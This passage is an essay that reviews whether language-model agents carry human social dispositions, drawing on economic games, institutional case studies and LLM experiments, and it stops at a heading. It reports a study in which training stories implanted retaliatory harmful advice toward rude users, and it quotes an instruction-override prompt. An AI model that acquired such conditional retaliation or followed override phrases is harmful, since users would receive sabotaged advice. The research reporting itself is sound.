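# Do language-model agents inherit the social dispositions that human institutions rely on?

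## The dispositions, the games that measure them and the agents that play

Human institutions, such as courts, companies and scientific journals, consist of lasting rules, roles and sanctions, but the rules never cover everything. A journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three unpaid reviewers and cannot check how much time they spend on it. A reviewer could skim the abstract, write a page of plausible remarks and receive the same thanks as a colleague who spent a weekend redoing the calculations. Some reviewers do this, but most read the paper, and peer review works, to the extent that it does, because they do. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness* gives more everyday examples: people walk past unlocked doors, finders return wallets with the cash still inside, and businesses operate under contracts that leave many things unspecified.

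Social dispositions are part of the explanation. These are people's lasting tendencies to treat others in a certain way, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Some institutions rely on these dispositions more than others. Companies now give reviewing, purchasing and budgeting work to language-model agents. An agent is a language model with a goal, some tools and a memory, and it acts over many steps. These agents learn from human writing and are then trained further to be helpful and harmless. Do they have the dispositions that keep most people honest when no rule compels them to be? If they have them only in part, or only under some instructions, which human institutions could still govern them?

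### The dispositions

Direct reciprocity means helping partners who have helped you and harming those who have harmed you. A nurse covers a colleague's shift in March, and the colleague covers one for the nurse in April. Indirect reciprocity involves third parties, as when people help those known to have helped others. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023), an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in experiments of this kind, distinguishes a "downstream" form, in which someone helps to earn a good name and receive help later, from an "upstream" form, in which someone who has received help passes it on to a stranger.

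Fairness is a concern that shares and procedures be acceptable to everyone involved. Economists often use a narrower idea, inequality aversion, which is a dislike of unequal outcomes whether one is behind or ahead. It can lead people to turn down a bad offer that would leave them behind, or to give money away when they are ahead.

Guilt is distress at having wronged somebody or let them down. It can arise when nobody else knows, and it pushes people to make amends. Economists use a narrower concept, guilt aversion, which is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Shame is distress at how one looks to others, and it pushes people to hide or conform. The difference matters to institutions because a reviewer who is prone to guilt doesn't need to be watched, while shame works only when people have an audience or imagine one.

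Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so economists have built a few games, played for real money, to measure how much people will pay to act on one.

### Five games and how people play them

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two people choose at the same moment, without knowing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, used one version in which both players earn 500 points if both cooperate and 200 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 800 and the cooperator 90. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (800 against 500, or 200 against 90), and yet two defectors end up with less than two cooperators. In general notation the payoffs satisfy

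T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S,

where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The second condition ensures that mutual cooperation yields the largest joint total. Any situation with this tension, in which each does better by not cooperating and all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

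Players who care only about money should always defect when they meet once and anonymously, but many people cooperate anyway. The usual benchmark is a cooperation rate of about 37%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) takes this figure from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), which pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter and colleagues found the same rate among British students, who cooperated in an average of 2.96 of eight one-shot games. Workers on an online marketplace for small tasks cooperated in 3.91 of the eight, or 49%. The students' rate also ranged from 28% to 49% depending on the payoffs, so 37% is better read as the middle of a range than as a fixed rate.

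The reasons the rate varies are less settled. Mengel concluded that in one-shot games the risk of cooperating with someone who defects explains the variation better than the temptation to defect does. In a post for LSE Business Review, she illustrated the difference with a television show whose finalists choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no extra risk, and contestants split surprisingly often. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only games that meet both conditions above, and the effect of risk largely vanished, though this restriction halved the sample. In their own experiments, the most robust influence was how much more both players gain from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

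The **public goods game** extends the dilemma to a group. The version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, made standard has four players with 20 tokens each. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whether or not they contributed. If gᵢ is player i's contribution, player i earns

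πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄),

because 1.6 divided by four is 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Now let one player hold back while the other three contribute everything: the pot holds 60, grows to 96 and pays 24 to each, so the free-rider walks away with 44 and the contributors with 24. A lone contributor among three free-riders fares worst of all, with 8 tokens against their 28.

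Each token in the pot earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to its contributor, who loses 0.6 whatever the others do. A selfish player who plays only once therefore has no reason to contribute.

Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this if all players care only about their own money, can reason by backward induction, and know these things about one another. Suppose the experimenter announces exactly ten periods. In period ten, a selfish player contributes nothing, because there is no later period in which others might contribute in response. In period nine, every player can foresee this, so nothing they do will alter anyone's choice in period ten, and a selfish player again contributes nothing. The same reasoning applies to period eight, and so on back to the first. These assumptions are strong, and a selfish player who suspects that some of the others reciprocate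 has a good reason to contribute early and stop late.

People typically contribute around half of their tokens at first and then less and less. The average contribution over whole experiments is 37.7%, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. Fehr and Gächter found that by the last period between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing and the rest contributed little. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas of known length, cooperation in the final round is similarly low, usually between 10% and 20%.

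*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline mainly to conditional cooperators who only partly match what others give, rather than to a selfish minority or to players slowly learning the incentives. In the experiment, 140 students in Zurich filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, 23% gave nothing whatever the others did, 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no pattern. The same students also played ten periods in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. If everyone gives a little less than they expect others to give, contributions fall even in a group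 with no committed free-riders. A population made up mostly of people willing to cooperate can therefore still fail to sustain contributions.

In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything, but most people give something, on average a little over a quarter. In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a split, and both players receive nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers the minimum. In a meta-analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offer 40% on average and that responders reject 16% of offers. A 40% offer is ambiguous evidence of generosity, because the proposer may simply fear rejection. Dictators, who can't be rejected, give less. Rejections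 in the ultimatum game show that some people will give up money to deny a gain to someone who has treated them badly.

The **trust game** measures trust and trustworthiness separately. In the original design, two anonymous players receive $10 each. The sender passes any part of the $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver then returns any amount. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing, and the pair forgo up to $20. Johnson and Mislin found that across 84 runs of the game, senders passed on an average of 51% of their endowment and receivers returned 37% of what they had available. (The published version, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), extends the collection to 162 runs and more than 23,000 participants.) On those averages, a sender who passes on $5.10 gets back roughly $5.60, a small profit. But the results varied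 widely between experiments, with the average share sent ranging from 9% to 89% of the endowment.

Most people who trust do not seem to be making that calculation. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe experiments with a simpler trust game, in which a player either keeps $5 or hands it to a stranger, for whom it becomes $20, and the stranger then returns $10 or keeps everything. In two studies, 64% and 56% of players handed over the money. Given how likely they thought repayment was, and the odds they demanded before accepting an ordinary gamble, only 30% should have done so. The strangers returned the $10 more often than players expected, in 79% and 90% of cases. In another comparison, around 60% of students cooperated in a trust game, but only about a third did in a game with the same payoffs modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose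 simultaneously. Dunning and colleagues conclude that people trust largely because they feel they ought to, and that withholding trust would insult the other person. The disposition a game brings out therefore depends on how people understand the situation as well as on the payoffs, which matters when the player is a language-model agent whose only information about the situation is a written description.

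### From language model to player

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of mostly human text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The text includes apologies, feuds, advice columns and meeting minutes, so a model that predicts it well has to capture a good deal about how people treat one another. The text also includes textbooks that explain why a rational player defects. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a letter by an honest person as easily as one by a swindler.

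Post-training narrows this range. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare its answers and reinforce the better ones. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. This training produces the persona that users meet, typically a polite and helpful assistant.

The operator, the person or company that deploys the agent, then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any task. For example, the operator might tell the model that it buys supplies for a hospital and should seek the lowest price. Tools turn the model into an agent. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out (a search, a payment, an email) and adds the result to the text that the model continues from. Memory works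 in much the same way, with the software adding notes or earlier messages to the text. A tendency to cooperate could come from any of these layers, and researchers cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

Researchers turn a game into text so that a language model can play it. Affonso builds each prompt from three parts: the rules, the history so far and a question. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model is told that it will play ten rounds with another player and that each chooses Option J or Option F. If both choose J, each earns 3 points, and if both choose F, each earns 1. If they choose differently, the player who chose F earns 5 and the other earns 0. In round seven, the prompt also lists both players' choices from the first six rounds. The model answers with a letter, usually after some written reasoning, and a program calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the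 next prompt. Affonso uses neutral letters, varied at random, instead of "cooperate" and "defect" because those words would hint at the proper answer. The prompt also gives the number of rounds, so a model can use backward induction if it is capable of it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) placed seven agents in a 15-round public goods game, again with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Because the pot is split seven ways, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so the incentive to free-ride is stronger than in the four-player version. Each agent saw its own record for the previous five rounds and anonymous data on the others, and had to give reasons for its decision. The researchers deliberately avoided suggesting whether agents should pursue their own payoff or the group's.

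In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, human players could lose money by being generous, whereas a model plays for points that it can't spend. Careful prompting doesn't remove this difference, which is one reason researchers dispute how much a model's choices in these games reveal about any standing disposition.

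## How human institutions depend on their members' dispositions

If well-written rules could make anyone behave well, it would matter little to an institution whether its members, human or artificial, have social dispositions. The argument that it does matter has four steps:

1. An institution's rules never cover everything its members might do.
2. Enforcing the rules costs time, money or goodwill, and somebody has to be willing to pay.
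3. Institutions therefore run partly on motives that they do not create.
4. An institution would work worse if its members lacked those motives.

The first two premises are easy to support, but the third is harder because self-interest might fill the gaps in the rules, and institutions may produce some of the motives they depend on.

### Gaps in the rules

Trade between companies should be a hard case for the first premise, since companies have lawyers and a lot of money at stake. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Larger companies usually planned their major deals with care but handled routine orders loosely. A buyer would send an order form with its own terms on the back, the seller would reply with a form that carried different terms, and clerks would file both without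 reading the small print. One large packaging manufacturer audited its orders for five days in four different years. In 1953, 75% of the orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract, and in 1956 the figure was still 59.5%. These orders carried real risks for the manufacturer because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and couldn't salvage it afterwards.

Companies also ignored the contracts they did have. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller for the seller's expenses so far and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. Few disputes went to court. In fiscal year 1961, private contracts accounted for 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions filed in US federal district courts, or just under 5%.

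Macaulay describes two norms that most businessmen accepted, keeping commitments and standing behind one's product, but he gives more space to self-interest. Sellers wanted repeat orders, purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers, and some buyers sent suppliers "report cards" with grades. Among the contract cases that companies fought to the appeal courts, perhaps the most common involved dealers who had no future business to protect because a manufacturer had cancelled their franchise. That pattern fits self-interest at least as well as honour. The study is good evidence that rules leave large gaps, but much weaker evidence that social dispositions fill them.

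Employment contracts leave similar gaps. An employer can specify hours and pay but can hardly specify how carefully someone checks an invoice. Economists study this with gift-exchange experiments, in which one player offers a wage and another, the worker, chooses how much effort to give. More effort costs the worker more, so a selfish worker who will never meet the employer again gives the minimum whatever the wage. In the laboratory, workers typically give more effort when offered higher wages, even without the prospect of future business. In some field versions the extra effort faded within a few hours, so employers probably can't count on the laboratory effect lasting.

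### Who does the enforcing

Even a state that pays its enforcers can't check everyone. Tax agencies audit only a fraction of returns, and several have tried appealing to motives other than fear of a fine, such as by writing to late payers that most people pay on time or by publishing debtors' names. Some of these trials raised payments and others had no detectable effect. A letter about what other people do changes neither the tax owed nor the fine, so when it works, a wish to do one's share is a plausible reason. But the letter also reminds people that the agency is watching them, so fear of a fine may explain part of the response.

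Many communities manage shared resources without a state enforcer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) sets out eight design principles common among the self-governed systems that have lasted for generations. They include clear boundaries, a say for most users in making the rules, and cheap local ways to settle conflicts. Two of the principles concern enforcement. Users monitor one another or choose monitors who answer to them, and they apply graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences.

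The first penalty for breaking a rule is often too small to outweigh the gain. Ostrom explains it as a way to show the offender that others have noticed and still extend their trust, and to show everyone else that somebody is checking. This works well on a farmer who took extra water in a bad week and wants to stay in good standing with the neighbours. But a farmer who cares only about water would accept the same penalty and keep taking extra, at least until the sanctions escalated.

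Monitoring also creates its own free-rider problem. A farmer who spends the night watching the canal protects everyone's water but loses a night's sleep, so a selfish farmer leaves the job to somebody else. Ostrom's solution assumes that the population includes selfish people, conditional cooperators and "willing punishers", who will rebuke or fine free-riders even when doing so leaves them worse off, as some people do in laboratory games. Official monitoring jobs reduce the need for such volunteers, but the users still have to create the jobs and either pay people to do them or take turns.

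Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, a study of forests in Ethiopia's Bale Mountains, comes close to testing the fourth premise. A programme that began in 2000 gave groups of Arsi Oromo herders shared rights over blocks of forest where cattle had been eating the young trees. About 46% of the groups banned grazing for two to five months a year. Members enforced the bans themselves, with a warning for the first violation, fines for the second and third, and possible expulsion for the fourth. The study compared 51 groups. Some had bans, some had mostly cooperative members, some had both and some had neither.

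To measure cooperativeness, Rustagi had 709 members play an anonymous public goods game once, in pairs. Each player started with six birr, about a day's wage, and each birr contributed paid both players 0.75 birr. As in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, players stated how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might contribute, so they didn't have to guess what the partner would do. Rustagi then scored each group by how closely its members' contributions rose with those of their partners.

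Groups with neither a ban nor a cooperative majority averaged 48 young trees per hectare. Groups with only a cooperative majority had practically the same number. Groups with only a ban had about 15 more, but that difference could be due to chance (p > 0.30). Groups with both had about 35 more than groups with neither, the only statistically significant difference of the three.

Bans and cooperative neighbours were not assigned at random, so some other advantage could explain why some groups were more successful. To check this, Rustagi compared young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, with young conifers, which cattle avoid, and found the gain only among the broadleaf trees. Better soil or more rain would presumably have helped both. Cooperative members also spent twice as much time monitoring the forest in groups with bans as in groups without them. However, the comparison divides only 51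 groups into four categories, so the exact sizes of the differences are unreliable.

An earlier paper, *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, 2010), found that groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better. The later results suggest that these groups did so only where they had a rule to enforce. The fourth premise therefore looks right for this kind of institution, with the addition that cooperative members also need rules.

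### Markets that run on almost nothing

Ostrom herself says that a model of purely selfish players predicts behaviour well in auctions and competitive markets. In 1993 the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published a more extreme result, using traders that could not pursue their own interests intelligently.

Gode and Sunder's market was a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Each seller has a private cost for every unit, and each buyer has a private value. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that students in his course on program trading wanted to compete against a strategy of his, so he and Gode wrote one in a single line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their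 value. Six buyers and six sellers running this program captured around 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as human traders, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

Random bids and asks can produce efficient trading partly because efficiency measures only the total gains, however buyer and seller divide them. If a buyer values a unit at $120 and a seller can supply it for $70, a trade at any price in between creates $50 of gains, and random bidding soon produces a bid that meets or exceeds an ask. Buyers with high values tend to make the highest bids, and sellers with low costs the lowest asks, so the trades that create the most value tend to happen first.

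Critics have objected to how Gode and Sunder interpreted this. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders who were free to trade at a loss reached about 90% efficiency, and their prices did not converge. The ban on losses therefore matters, and Gode and Sunder counted it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market organiser knows what a good is worth to a buyer, so none could stop her from overpaying. In their view, the ban is an assumption that traders look after themselves. They also dispute that prices converge under the ban: the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 in their simulations and 1.70 with human traders. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* adds that the original results depend crucially on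 a subtle assumption about the trading protocol.

Gjerstad and Shachat seem right that the traders' behaviour matters. But refusing to trade at a loss requires no concern for anyone else, so the experiment remains a strong counterexample to the claim that every institution needs social motives. Its scope is narrow, though, because the software completed every trade, so a seller couldn't ship faulty goods and a buyer couldn't refuse to pay. The companies Macaulay studied had to worry about both. A double auction can require very little of its traders because somebody else has built the exchange and runs it honestly.

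### Motives that institutions produce

The third premise also assumes that people's motives come from outside the institutions they join. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this indirectly by running bargaining games in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers and wage workers in rural Missouri. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) recounts that people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. Offers also tended to be more equal where people bought more of their food in markets. Large communities and markets both involve frequent dealings with strangers, and people may have learned norms of fairness from institutions that reward fairness. But these are correlations, and fair-minded people may instead have found it easier to build markets and large communities.

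The Ethiopian forests provide stronger evidence. Groups closer to a livestock market had both more cooperative members and more grazing rules. Rustagi's explanation is that people at these markets buy animals from strangers who know more about the animals and whom they may never see again, so those who attend often have the most use for rules and honest habits. Rustagi describes the market locations as the result of a historical experiment, which makes it less likely that cooperative people attracted the markets.

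Experience can also weaken dispositions. Ostrom describes an experiment in which 136 people played a prisoner's dilemma once and then ranked the outcomes. Forty percent preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, even though exploitation paid them substantially more. In another experiment, 72 people played 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom defected, before ranking the outcomes. Only 19% of the 72 ranked mutual cooperation higher.

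Institutions and their members' dispositions therefore depend on each other, so the third premise is too strong. Institutions rely on motives that no single institution creates, but that institutions together help to form and maintain. This complicates the idea that a language model could inherit human dispositions from text. The people who wrote the text lived among markets, courts and neighbours that kept rewarding some habits and punishing others. A model might learn those habits without being subject to whatever maintains them in people.

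### From auctions to peer review

These cases suggest that institutions tend to depend more on their members' dispositions when members could shirk unnoticed and when they have to enforce the rules themselves.

| Institution | What holds members to the rules | What members must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | Software that matches bids and completes every trade | Refusal to trade at a loss |
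| Regular trade between companies | Repeat orders, reputation and, rarely, courts | Foresight, and some honesty where faults are hard to detect |
| Taxation | Audits and fines that reach a fraction of taxpayers | Some willingness to pay when evasion would go unnoticed |
| Self-governed commons | Monitoring and graduated sanctions by users | Conditional cooperation and a willingness to monitor and punish |
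| Peer review | An editor who sees only the finished report | Care over work that almost nobody checks |

How much an institution depends on its members' dispositions can change with its members. A company has reason to protect its reputation because it will still exist next year under the same name, but an operator can copy an AI agent, replace it or run it under a new identity. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that this weakens institutions built on lasting identities, reputation and reciprocity.

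Designers can also try to make an institution depend less on its members' dispositions. Törnberg points out that norms of reciprocity and the effort of producing a paper have helped to sustain peer review, whereas research agents have no established professional obligations and can produce papers at scale. He proposes that operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them when their agents submit papers. Reviewing would then depend less on conscience. Törnberg acknowledges that credits could also reward superficial reviews and collusion. He suggests reviewing the reviews as one remedy, but someone would have to do that carefully too.

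## What would count as inheriting a disposition

Suppose a researcher asks a purchasing agent to define fairness, and it writes a good paragraph about equal shares, need and effort. The researcher then asks how it would divide $100 between itself and another company's agent in the dictator game, and it says it would give away half. But when it plays the game and nobody mentions fairness, it keeps everything.

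This agent states a norm when asked, but it doesn't act on the norm unprompted when doing so means giving something up. If the researcher added "be fair" to the prompt, the agent might well hand over $50, but somebody would have had to think of adding it. Institutions most need unprompted fairness, because their rules leave gaps that nobody has thought about.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models on what they know about altruism, how altruistic they say they are, and how often they choose the altruistic option. All 24 tended to sort words such as "generous" under concern for others and words such as "greedy" under self-interest. On a questionnaire about their own altruism, they averaged 77.5% of the maximum score. In 17 dilemmas with two options each, they picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, with individual models ranging from 48% to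 85%. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap", but a questionnaire score and a share of choices are not on the same scale, so the 12-point difference means little by itself. The models were also advising an imaginary friend, so the altruistic option required no sacrifice from them. More usefully, the study found that a model's questionnaire score did not reliably predict its choices (r = 0.36, p = 0.08), though 24 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

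*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing unprompted action. It used 550 simulated scenes where an agent could reach an ordinary goal either properly or improperly, for instance by using a crosswalk or walking straight across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

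Some of this failure seems to come from overlooking the relevant objects rather than disregarding the norm. Giving Gemini 3 Pro a written description of those objects, without the norm, raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms from a database raised compliance only to 24.5%. However, the descriptions were a sizeable hint, because whoever wrote them had already picked out what mattered in each scene.

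Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), a report on agents that worked and competed with one another, reaches a similar conclusion about the norms and habits of cooperation that people developed over millennia. Language models "have inherited the content of that history", but "they don't necessarily carry the disposition produced by it".

Agents can inherit only part of even the content of human norms, because many norms are local and unwritten. *NormGym* (2026) placed agents in communities with unfamiliar norms and found that they learned from their own violations but not from watching others comply or offend.

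### Imitation, reward and character

A disposition might pass from people to a model through imitation of human conduct in text, through reward in post-training, or through the character that training gives the model. The disposition would be stable in a different way depending on the route.

Models begin to imitate people early in training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models already distinguish kinds of moral language after pretraining, and that post-training rearranges this structure rather than introducing it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors, patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, appeared after roughly 0.22% of the training tokens. Researchers could still use these early patterns to steer the finished model. But a model needs such patterns to write convincing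 villains as well as friends, so their presence is evidence that it knows about the traits rather than that it has them. If a model only imitated, its conduct would follow whatever kind of person the prompt suggested. Its average behaviour over many prompts might look human, but we could predict little about its behaviour under one prompt from its behaviour under another.

Reward could make conduct steadier. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares post-training to the social pressure people exert by rewarding cooperative partners and excluding others. If reward shapes a model's conduct, that conduct should be steady in situations that resemble the training and unreliable elsewhere, and models should differ according to what their developers rewarded. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after training to follow instructions. Llama became more willing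 to let personal preferences override cultural norms, whereas DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norms. Rewarding helpfulness may not produce reciprocity, because a model that learned to please whoever is talking might keep cooperating with a partner who exploits it.

The third route has its fullest statement in *The persona selection model*, an essay which proposes that pretraining gives a model a repertoire of characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example, in which the Assistant gives response y to input x, works as evidence about who the Assistant is. For any candidate character c,

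P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c | x),

so characters who would probably have responded that way become more likely. If the essay is right, traits should travel together. Training a model to be considerate in one task should make it more considerate in tasks that the training never covered, because considerate people tend to be considerate generally. The result is still a spread of possible characters, though, and a prompt can shift it. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* notes that normally helpful models sometimes slide into unsettling alter egos.

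*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how a model can acquire a conditional trait in this way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human helpers. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, up from 0.3% before training, and in none with polite users. It had picked up something like retaliation from fictional people. In other experiments it copied habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, which suggests that a model's existing character affects whom it imitates.

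How stable a model's character is may depend on when the model acquires it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents used to train small models. Models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining chose fewer risky options in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Models that saw the same reflections only at the end of pretraining showed no such improvement, although they resisted attempts to talk them into harmful answers at least as well as the first group. Values learned late may therefore be "a thin overlay", as Minder and colleagues put it. But the dilemmas required models to choose between two written options, not to act, and the largest models had three billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies deploy as agents.

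### Seven tests

Philosophers who call themselves dispositionalists hold that to want something is, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. One fair split in one game is therefore weak evidence. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, adds that a value-like disposition should survive superficial changes and persist when no approval is on offer. Seven tests make these demands concrete:

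1. **It appears without prompting.** Nobody tells the agent to be fair or hints that fairness is the subject.
2. **It survives rewording.** The agent behaves in much the same way when the names, the story or the order of the options change but the payoffs do not. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports a failure here. The weight that models appeared to give to other people's payoffs shifted when the researchers reversed the order of the nine options.
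3. **It bears a cost.** Since an agent can't spend points, a better cost is often progress on the task that its operator assigned.
4. **It depends on the partner's conduct in the human way.** An agent that cooperates with everyone, including persistent cheats, is generous or merely compliant, but it isn't reciprocating.
5. **It resists contrary instructions.** If one line in a system prompt turns a fair agent ruthless, its stronger disposition is to follow instructions.
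6. **It persists across model versions.** Otherwise an institution built around this year's agents may not suit next year's.
7. **It has an identifiable internal cause.** Researchers can find something inside the model, change it, and see the behaviour change in several situations, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did for giving.

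An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others, and how much each failure matters depends on the institution. Resistance to contrary instructions matters much more in peer review, where the agent's operator might want a rival's paper rejected, than in an auction that doesn't rely on goodwill.

### People fail some of them too

Rewording a game can change whether people cooperate. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* recounts an experiment in which American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate in a "Community Game" as in an otherwise identical "Wall Street Game". But *Investigating Dishonesty* notes that such effects vanish in prisoner's dilemmas where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The name therefore seems to change what people expect of their partner more than what they want. This makes the rewording test harder to interpret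 for models too, because a new name may carry information about the partner. The order of the options in a prompt carries no such information, so a model that responds to the order fails the test more clearly than the students did.

Cost also affects whether people cooperate. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that game-show contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake.

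People do better on stability over time. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) had Norwegians play several games in two rounds about four months apart and compared them with an American sample. The paper classed 70.8% of the responses as highly stable, though the standard was lenient, since someone whose cooperation changed by almost a third of the scale still counted as highly stable. Earlier behaviour did predict later behaviour. Norwegians who had given nothing in the first round cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second, against roughly 50% for those who had given something.

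Behaviour in one game predicts behaviour in another only weakly. Among the Norwegians, giving in the dictator game had a correlation of 0.22 with contributions to a public good, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Its correlation with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, however, reports that people tended to behave consistently across ten different situations.

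It would therefore be unfair to deny that agents have social dispositions just because their behavior is inconsistent. Their consistency should be compared with that of people facing the same change in wording, stakes or partner. People are held to an even lower standard of evidence about internal causes. Journal editors, for example, don't ask for evidence of what happens in a reviewer's brain.

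### Why not judge by behaviour alone?

The brain scan suggests an objection to the seventh test. If an agent reliably reviews papers with care, a journal may have no reason to want to know more. A tax office, after all, collects the same money from people who pay out of conscience as from people who fear an audit. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person, who wants to do the right thing, from the continent person, who does it despite wanting to do otherwise, but as Zare points out, the two may act identically. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a similarly practical approach, asking whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its outputs. It accepts that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

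Much of this seems right. A journal doesn't need a theory of consciousness before it uses an agent. But saying that an agent does something "reliably" is a prediction. The editor has seen some reviews and must guess what the agent will do with an unfamiliar topic, after an update, or under new instructions from its operator. Past reviews support that guess only if whatever produced them will still affect what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about altruism, noting that a model may give generously in one game because it has learned a general pattern or because it is responding to cues specific to that game.

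Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide evidence that similar behaviour can conceal such differences. They trained versions of a small Llama model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Some versions leaned Democratic after the first stage of training and still did after the third. Others were neutral or leaned Republican at first and came to lean Democratic later. The researchers then pushed all of them towards the Republican answers.

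Models that resist instructions to change their answers don't necessarily resist retraining. When a prompt told the models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer, versions that had started out neutral switched on 54% of the questions they had answered the Democratic way. Versions that had leaned Democratic from the start switched on 11%, and those that had once leaned Republican switched on only 6%. But further training on Republican answers changed 83% of the once-Republican versions' answers, compared with 28% for the versions that had always leaned Democratic.

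The experiment offers limited support for the reply. Models face no consequences for their survey answers, and the "Democratic" group included any version above a fairly low threshold, so some of the differences may reflect how strongly each version ended up leaning. Even so, the results make it risky to infer from an agent's present conduct how it will respond to pressure. Editors can't see what drives human reviewers either, but they have long experience of how people who review carefully once tend to behave the next time. They have little such experience with agents, and an operator may have retrained an agent since its last review.

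## Fairness and generosity

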